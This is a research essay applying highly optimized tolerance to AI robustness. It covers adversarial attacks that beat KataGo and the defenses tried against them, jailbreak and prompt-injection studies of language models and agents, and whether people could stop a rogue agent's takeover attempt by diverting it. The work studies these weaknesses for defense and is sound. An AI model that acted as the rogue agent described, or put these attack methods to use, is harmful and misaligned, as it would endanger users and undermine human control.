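The comparison between organisms and AI agents is weakest on how a target prepares for attack. Evolution can't foresee an attack or test a defense in advance. Chestnuts in Virginia could not evolve resistance to a fungus that was still in Asia, and the rabbits adapted only after most of them had died. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, 2006) describes genomes as carrying information about past environments. An AI agent may be able to read about how similar agents failed, attack copies of itself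 and change its design before an opponent acts. It might therefore adapt without generations of losses, although how quickly it could repair itself is a separate question.

Foresight does not guarantee a quick repair, as the effort to restore the American chestnut shows. Breeders have known that a blight kills the tree and that Asian chestnuts tolerate it, and they have crossed the species since the 1920s. Their first hybrids could not compete in American forests. Nearly a century later, the more resistant trees still tended to have less American ancestry, apparently because resistance depends on many genes. An AI agent could try new versions much faster than breeders can, because software doesn't need years to grow. But if its weakness depended on many parts of its design, the agent might also struggle to remove it without losing some of the ability that made it dangerous.

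## Whether trained agents fit the model: the test of superhuman Go programs

Natural selection keeps traits that worked in past conditions, and training does something similar to an AI agent by reducing its average error. The hypothetical designer in Doyle and Carlson's model of highly optimized tolerance also minimizes an average loss, so almost every term in the model has a counterpart in machine learning.

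| In the HOT models | In a trained agent |
|---|---|
| A spark or other disturbance | A situation the agent may meet |
| How often the disturbance occurs | How often the situation appears in training |
| Firebreaks, or units of protection | Network capacity and training effort devoted to the situation |
| The loss | The agent's error |

If the model applies to trained agents, they should do best in situations that are common in training and worst in those that almost never occur there, unless a mistake in one of those rare situations has enormous consequences.

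### Where the translation may fail

Trained agents differ from forests in three ways that could prevent this. What they learn in one situation can protect them in others, they can reason on the spot, and their training can include opponents.

Learning can carry over to new problems, whereas a firebreak in one corner of a forest does not protect the opposite corner. A child who learns to add, for example, can do sums that no teacher ever set. An agent that generalized that well might have no severe weakness, even in situations it had never encountered.

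Unlike a forest, which can't rearrange its firebreaks after a spark lands, an agent can also consider several responses to a problem, predict the consequences of each and discard the bad ones. This helps only if it judges the consequences correctly, and that judgment comes from the same training.

Finally, a training opponent looks for weak points, unlike sparks, which fall without regard to the layout of the forest. When a weakness loses contests, the opponent keeps returning to it, so it comes up often in training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that idealized versions of self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

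Maxim Raginsky's essay *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025) applies HOT to AI through layers instead of budgets. Complex systems hide the details of their lower layers behind a simple interface, as the internet's protocols do. This makes them efficient, but it also lets someone hijack them through a layer nobody is watching. Raginsky argues that developers push language models into a HOT state by training them intensively on human feedback, and that language itself has the same layered structure. A reader who focuses on a sentence's meaning can miss a word printed twice, and the essay includes a deliberate example. The essay argues by analogy and reports no experiments. It gives a reason to expect that people can manipulate any system that communicates, but no way to tell how severe the weakness will be or whether more training would reduce it.

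### An older argument about accuracy

A more precise argument came from image recognition. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which accuracy conflicts with robustness to attack. A classifier has to choose between two answers. One clue is right 95 percent of the time, and an attacker can't change it much. Many other clues are each only slightly informative but together almost always right, and an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes.

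A classifier that uses only the sturdy clue is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack. Using the faint clues as well makes it more accurate, but also more exposed. If the sturdy clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

pδ/(1 − p).

With p at 0.95, raising ordinary accuracy from 95 to 99 percent lowers this limit from 95 to 19 percent.

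No amount of data or computing removes the conflict from this problem, but later work questioned whether real problems resemble it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, found that in several standard image collections, images from different categories differ by much more than attackers usually change an image in such tests. In principle, a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on those images, and the conflict seen in practice would come from training methods that fail to find such a classifier. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed in the same year that extra unlabeled examples could shrink the loss of accuracy. The 2019 result therefore proves that the conflict can exist, but not that it exists in every trained system.

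Go is a useful test because it has no fundamental tradeoff between ordinary and worst-case performance (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). One player's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player would never lose from a winning position, however strangely the opponent played.

### Why Go is a demanding test

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

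KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and its network learns to predict both the search results and the winner of each game.

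KataGo has all three advantages that forests lack. It generalizes well enough to beat the best human players in positions that neither side has seen, it searches before every move, and it trains against an opponent that is always trying to win. An attacker can only place stones or pass. If KataGo still has a severe weakness, then neither great skill nor training against an opponent is enough to rule one out.

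### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to later ones that searched more and more deeply, and it learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the results to predict KataGo's replies.

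The first attacker won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict rules that computers use. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games after training with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo had used. The researchers then gave KataGo a handwritten rule about passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected program. They trained a new attacker against that program.

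The new attacker found a much more serious flaw. It places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the nearly helpless group inside it, but it misses many chances to do so. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the ring, and KataGo loses so many stones in the capture that it cannot recover.

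This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. The attacker used only 600 visits. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one data-center graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at just under 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10 percent.

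The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but most human amateurs easily beat the attacker, so it is not a better Go player overall. KataGo blunders because the position is unusual, not because the task is beyond its ability in any ordinary sense, since capturing the group inside the ring is trivial for an amateur. This is the kind of failure that the fragility argument predicts.

Rings of this kind are rare in self-play, which probably explains why KataGo handles them so badly. KataGo trained against an opponent, but both sides used the same network and so had the same blind spot. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side has a reason to attack it, so the mistake goes uncorrected and the position stays rare. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal with identical reasoning may discourage exploration. Wang and colleagues also examined the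 network's internals and found a few signals in its deep layers that changed sharply when a single stone broke the ring.

### Human players, other programs and deeper search

Wang and colleagues then tested their attacker against two other superhuman programs that it had never practiced against. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win none.

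Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the ring attack from records of the games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The weakness is therefore general enough for a person to describe and reuse, rather than a single memorized sequence of moves.

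Deeper search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker still won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 percent of another 50 when it used 10 million. At 10 million visits, KataGo searches over 2,000 times as much as at 4,096, and a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so it probably corrects the network's mistake only when it goes far enough ahead to reach the capture.

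### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used just 32 visits. This small change in training stopped the known attack but not a variant of it. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the newer networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

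Tseng and colleagues also attacked later networks, which had received more of this training. Adapting the old attack raised its success from 0 back to 92 percent and took 8 percent as much computing power as the defense. More search again made attacks less successful. Against the December 2023 network, an adapted ring attack won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. A human expert can also beat this network when it uses minimal search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack requires more precision as the search gets deeper.

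The same network had a second weakness that didn't involve rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the number needed for superhuman play. This fits the HOT account closely, because the rule almost never affects which move is best, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the exception.

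In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The gift attack then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, and the earlier ring attack's success rate fell from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker, which uses a larger, more elongated ring. It won 75 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

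Their second defense was to train KataGo against the ring attacker, train the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95 percent of games. But it had not trained against the attacker from the final round, which won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. A separate attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

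The third defense changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and a ring can be too large for this to work well. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can directly influence every other. With deep search, it reached the level of top human players, but an adapted ring attack still beat it in 78 percent of games.

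The table gives the main results. Computing power is the attacker's total, including the training of any earlier attacker it was based on, as a share of the amount used to train the target.

| Target | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | Original ring | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Adapted ring | 47% | 13% |
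| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Adapted ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Adapted ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Separately trained ring | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Final-round ring | 42% | 26% |
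| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Adapted ring | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had very little training. Adapting the attack to it took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program.

### A lasting gap or one stubborn flaw

These results could mean that training leaves a gap between average and worst-case performance that greater skill does not close. They could also mean that Go programs happen to share one flaw, which becomes harder to exploit as developers work on it and which a better design will eventually remove.

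Some of the evidence favors the second reading. Nearly all the strong attacks use rings, and the vulnerable programs are all trained in much the same way. The network's design also seems to matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. This reduced the chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent on 24 recorded games against the ring attacker. But those games were fixed in advance, and nobody had trained an attacker against the new network, so it may still be vulnerable to new attacks. KataGo's patched networks also did very well against old ones.

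The trend in training compute is less encouraging for the defense, because attacks did not need steadily more of it as KataGo was patched. Adapting the ring attack took about 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,098 for December 2023 and only 293 for May 2024. Tseng and colleagues think the December attack was slow partly because of bad luck and an overly long training schedule, so these figures don't prove that attacks are getting easier to train. They do show that training one was still feasible after a year and a half of patching. The nine-round defense did better, since attackers trained separately against it made almost no progress once it searched deeply. It also required a lot of computing power, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

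That defense may also have made the program weaker at ordinary Go, since the defended version lost 66 percent of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022. The simplified settings that the researchers used in training may explain part of this. But the result suggests that making a program more robust can weaken its ordinary play in practice, even in a game where no law requires that tradeoff.

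The gift attack is evidence against a single flaw, and so is research on other programs. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues on a separate copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. The attack won 90 percent of games when the target played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used an automated search to find various weaknesses in a leading program that plays simulated football. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis's argument that self-play can produce "champions" that never become true "experts". This risk is greatest in games where perfect play depends on a pattern across the whole position that self-play rarely reveals.

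Training against more varied opponents might close more of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained with two-player methods, including leagues of different opponents, were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that have worked in poker and Stratego, and defenses that keep updating while an attacker learns. Nobody has shown that any of these would stop the ring attack in Go.

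The evidence so far better fits a lasting gap than a temporary one, at least for programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves. KataGo became stronger between 2022 and 2024, and its developer knew exactly which weakness to fix, yet new attacks kept working. These results are much weaker evidence about agents trained in other ways. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and KataGo's developer had already begun releasing larger, stronger networks that Tseng and colleagues did not test.

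In HOT, rare disturbances are dangerous because protection is scarce. But a shortage of training can't fully explain the gap in KataGo's defenses, because it needed less than a thousandth of its games to learn to defeat a known ring attack. At first KataGo hadn't learned about the attack, much as the simulated "hares" had learned from too few sparks. After the patch, what it had learned didn't carry over to other rings. Rings vary in size, in how many empty points they touch and in what lies inside them, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A person who understands the idea of a ring can handle nearly all of them, while KataGo seems to learn them a few at a time. No training budget is large enough to cover every variation separately, so protection becomes scarce again. An agent that learned the general idea would avoid this problem without needing more protection.

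All the trained attackers had a large advantage that people facing a takeover might lack: unlimited practice against frozen copies that did not learn from losing, and the ability to check how the target's network would respond to any position. Results against programs an attacker had not practiced on give some idea of what happens without this advantage. The attacker that beat KataGo 97 percent of the time won only about one game in 16 against Leela Zero and one in 29 against ELF OpenGo. Human players had much more success using the attack on other programs, but only after a program had discovered it by practicing on a copy.

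An attacker who can take away some of the target's options may need less skill. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents trained by self-play on small games, mostly simplified poker, and let an attacker remove some of their moves. In the poker games, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. People trying to contain an AI agent could do something similar by revoking its passwords or cutting its network access, though these games are far too simple to show how well that would work.

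Ordinary play did not expose KataGo's weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program and used it to analyze their own games since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either the passing flaw or the ring before their attackers did. The Go experiments are therefore strong evidence that a highly skilled agent can have a severe weakness, but they give little reason to expect the agent to encounter it by accident.

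## How robust current language-model agents are

KataGo learned a single game, almost entirely by playing against itself. Language-model agents learn from a vast range of human writing, practice on many kinds of task, and can reason in words about an unfamiliar situation before they act. If broader learning and greater ability remove severe weaknesses, each generation of these agents should be harder to exploit than the last.

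Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. For example, a person might ask an agent to summarize their email, and one message might contain text meant to make the agent send private files to a stranger. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants.

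### Larger models and the cost of attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are harder to fool. They used the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. For most experiments, they turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two answers, such as whether an email is spam. Even the smallest models could do most of these tasks, which made it fair to compare models of very different sizes. Each attack added a short string of text to an input that the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model changed its answer.

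Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task about word length, size seemed to make no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples of attacks than smaller ones, although they used more computing power overall. They also generalized better to attacks placed elsewhere in the input. In training, the attack text came at the end. When the researchers moved it to a point 90 percent of the way through the input, large models kept most of their protection,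 while small ones improved slowly or not at all. When they moved it to the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect any model. Similarly, KataGo learned to beat familiar ring attacks but lost to new ones.

Howe and colleagues also worked out how much computing power an attacker would need to succeed 2 percent of the time against spam classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. At any given model size, doubling the computing power used for training meant the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides double their computing power. But each increase in model size shifted the balance toward the defender, and if that continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing power than defending it. Robustness would then become easier to achieve as developers' resources grew, which is the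 opposite of what the strongest fragility claim requires. This forecast extends a trend well beyond the largest model in the study, and it comes from classifiers, which have a much simpler job than agents.

A success rate also doesn't show how much computing power an attack takes. A model that is broken on the first try and one that is broken on the tenth both count as broken after ten tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much computing power an attacker uses, on average, before half of a set of harmful requests have succeeded. An attack that uses a model's internal numbers to guide its search needed 20 times as much computing power against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion version. Much of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large. Ready-made templates, which take little computing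 power, needed only 2.8 times as much. Within ten tries, the templates still worked on 94 percent of requests to the larger model, compared with 99 percent for the smaller one. The smaller increase matters more because an attacker can choose whichever working method takes the least computing power.

Later stages of training sometimes made models easier to attack. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, released a copy after each stage. The templates worked on 50 percent of requests after the model learned to imitate good answers, 67 percent after it learned which answers people prefer, and 90 percent after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Safety training had mixed effects in a small Qwen3 model. It reduced the success rate of one attack, which uses another AI model to rewrite requests, from 98 to 75 percent, but raised that of the attack guided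 by internal numbers from 36 to 67 percent. Both results resemble highly optimized tolerance, because training to improve one thing made the model more vulnerable in another way. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may have enough capacity to avoid the tradeoff.

### Hijacking agents at work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one large public test of prompt injection, a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models as they used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final message showed no sign of it. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages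 that real attackers would often lack.

Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was only −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models were harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect robustness more than a model's general ability does.

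They then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks seem to carry over well from robust models to vulnerable ones but poorly in the other direction. This would make it harder to stop a very capable agent with attacks developed on weaker ones.

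### When AI systems do the attacking

Developers now use AI systems to look for attacks and then train their models to withstand them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play against a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. In scenarios from the public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had, and it reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

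OpenAI continued this training for its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of individual attempts at prompt injection through outside material, up from 96.23 percent, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. However, the test used automated attacks from the same program that had supplied the training, and KataGo also beat nearly every attacker that it had trained against. The jailbreak results are better evidence of general improvement, because OpenAI included attackers that it had kept out of training, and GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against those too. OpenAI's separate account of the model's development reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

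In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tried a more powerful attack, in which 16 AI agents worked together against one target. The agents tested injections, shared notes and built on each other's best attempts, with up to 320 queries to the target in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target used a tool unrelated to its task in exactly the way the agents wanted, for example by recording someone's blood pressure when its job was to book a tutor. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

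| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

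The last three models resisted almost no attacks, despite scoring high on tests of ability. The Gemini models became much more resistant, but the attackers also improved a great deal. When the same model was both attacker and target, the target withstood 150 queries in 17 percent of scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 82 percent for 3.7 Flash, 73 percent for 3.8 Flash and 87 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Defense improved greatly relative to attack between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and has roughly kept pace since.

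These tests were harder than real use in one way, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses that Google places around its models. The attackers' goals were also mostly harmless, so a target couldn't block the attacks just by detecting harmful actions.

The difference between strong and weak attackers matters most for takeover risk. In the main comparison, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three less capable Gemini models in every scenario. In further runs with other attackers, the best of the weaker models beat Argon in only about 3 percent of scenarios. People would be in the position of those weaker attackers if they faced an agent more capable than any AI system they could trust to help them.

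### A newer model that was easier to break

Robustness does not always improve from one release to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used automated jailbreaks to test three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. One method reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, while the other tried many versions and pursued the most promising ones. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the model's answer harmful.

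Attacks succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Claude Fable 5, and 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5 had the lowest rate regardless of how many judges had to agree that an attack succeeded, but Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1 had the highest rate when one or two judges were enough.

Part of the gap between the two Fable models may come from the test. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer AI model than the one used against Fable 5. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44 percent of the attempts, compared with 24 percent for Fable 5.1, and an empty answer can't be harmful. Among the attempts each model answered, the search method succeeded 9.7 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1 percent against Fable 5.1, a fairly small difference. The persuasive method succeeded 0.7 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5 percent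 against Fable 5.1. A somewhat better attacker seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in only one method.

In Anthropic's own tests, the related Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. But Fable 5.1 resisted the search method better than Fable 5 on requests that endangered children, where the method's success rate fell from 10.2 percent to 5.5 percent. An update can therefore make a model more restrained in one area and less restrained in another, which a single overall score would not show.

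### How to read a success rate

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 0.5 percent per attempt, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance of at least one success is 4.9 percent in 10 attempts, 39 percent in 100 and 99.3 percent in 1,000. A company whose agent reads thousands of documents from strangers should worry about the 99.3 percent figure. People trying to stop a takeover might have only a few attempts before the agent noticed and responded, in which case the 4.9 percent figure would be more relevant.

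Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much harder for an attacker than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, we would expect the model to resist every attempt in about 7 scenarios. It did so in 24, so most of its weakness was in about a third of the scenarios.

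An agent that resists an attack once is more likely to resist again in the same situation. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports. Without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight. In a coding environment, the same model did not fail once in 200 attempts.

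However, attackers can learn from earlier attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87 percent of the swarm's scenarios through 150 queries. If each query had carried the same independent risk, it would have resisted about 74 percent through 320 queries, but it resisted only 66 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the attackers became more effective as they shared what they had learned. Attackers can also reuse a discovery. In the competition, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

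Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable, even for the same model, so a single rate can easily mislead readers about how safe a model is. For Claude Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports a 5.5 percent attack success rate after 15 attempts in a general prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports 31.5 percent per attempt when the same model used a web browser without safeguards and the attacker adapted to its behavior.

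The choice of test can also change which model looks best. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that a group of leading models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks that continued over a conversation. According to SecurityWeek, one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the worst result in the public competition.

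The Decoder reports that attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test. If the scenarios are a fair sample of what the model will face, a true attack success rate of up to about 2 percent would still be consistent with that result. A new kind of attack could also do much better, as the swarm did against Gemini 4 Argon.

### Why a broken refusal is not a disabled agent

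A jailbreak gets a model to do things it was trained to refuse, without making it less skilled. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 8.19 percent of jailbreak attempts, and those answers were a problem because they were useful. A high jailbreak rate is therefore some evidence that an agent could do harm its developer had trained it not to do, but it is not evidence that people could stop the agent.

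Prompt injection is closer to what people would need against a rogue agent, since it can make an agent act against its current instructions and work competently for someone else. If people could place text where a rogue agent would read it, they might be able to divert or delay it. However, tests of prompt injection involve agents that are trying to serve a user and become confused about whose instructions to follow. An agent knowingly acting against people would have good reason to distrust anything they wrote. Developers are also training agents to ignore instructions in the material they read, which would make a rogue agent harder to divert this way.

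Better evidence about skill comes from tests in which an agent keeps the right goal but pursues it badly. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and asked agents to buy products that met a user's stated needs. In each task, exactly one product was best. They ran every task with and without the methods that real marketplaces use to steer customers, such as sponsored listings, biased rankings and fees that appear late. None of these methods involved false information, and the agent could always find the facts it needed before buying.

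Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time without steering and 17.3 percent with it. More reasoning helped. On a set of general shopping tasks with steering, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7 percent of the time when it reasoned briefly and 90.0 percent when it reasoned at length. Newer models also did better. With brief reasoning, OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 almost never chose the best product under steering, while GPT-5.5 did so 11.7 percent of the time.

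The improvement disappeared when the task grew. In a harder set of marketplaces, each had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning at length, bought the best product 90 percent of the time without steering. When someone else steered it by controlling what it saw first, it stopped on the first page and bought something merely acceptable in all 50 attempts. This is a good example of a robust yet fragile system, because the agent could clearly do the task but failed under steering.

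The weakness was also easy to reduce. Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the harder set from zero to 80 percent, while simply telling it to search widely and check its work raised the score to only 13 percent. A capable agent might set up similar checks for itself if it realized it was being steered.

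This stress test usually applied eight kinds of steering at once, so its results don't show how often agents fail in real shops. The failures were also mild. An agent that settles for an acceptable laptop is still functioning, and one that settled for an acceptable plan during a takeover attempt might still succeed. People might have a better chance of stopping it by controlling the information the agent uses for a few critical decisions where second best would not be good enough.

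### Which trends depend on the test

The clearest trend is that stronger attackers succeed more often, whether they use more computing power against small classifiers, make more attempts against Opus 4.6, or use a more capable model against Gemini. A low success rate for a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no severe weakness. It is also well established that training against an attack makes that attack less effective and that some of this protection carries over to new attacks, though the amount varies a great deal.

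Whether more capable agents are more robust depends heavily on the test. The link was weak across developers in the public competition, stronger within the Claude and Gemini families, and absent between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the marketplaces, more reasoning recovered most of the lost performance on small tasks, but on large ones GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the best product even with long reasoning. Greater ability seems to give developers and agents better ways to reduce a weakness, but they still have to apply them to the right problem.

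These results make it likely that agents in 2026 still have severe weaknesses, especially in their restraint and in deciding whose instructions to follow. They provide less evidence that these weaknesses will remain as severe as agents improve. Some failure rates have fallen more than tenfold between successive models, and no experiment has found a lower limit. But developers achieved much of that progress by repeatedly attacking their own models, so it may not extend to situations nobody has thought to test.

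## Whether a takeover attempt would fail without an attacker

People may not have a way to attack the agent ready when it tries to take control, so it matters whether the attempt would fail without one. Accidents as rare as large blackouts would almost never stop it, but an agent attempting a takeover would face much less familiar conditions than a power grid does, so its accidents might be more common.

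### Why a takeover would be unfamiliar

No agent has trained on a real takeover, because none has happened. An agent could rehearse parts of one, such as by practicing on a copy of a company's network, but it could not rehearse how governments, armies and the public would respond. Training does almost nothing to optimize how an agent handles situations that only a takeover would produce, so under highly optimized tolerance (HOT), the agent's worst failures would occur in those situations.

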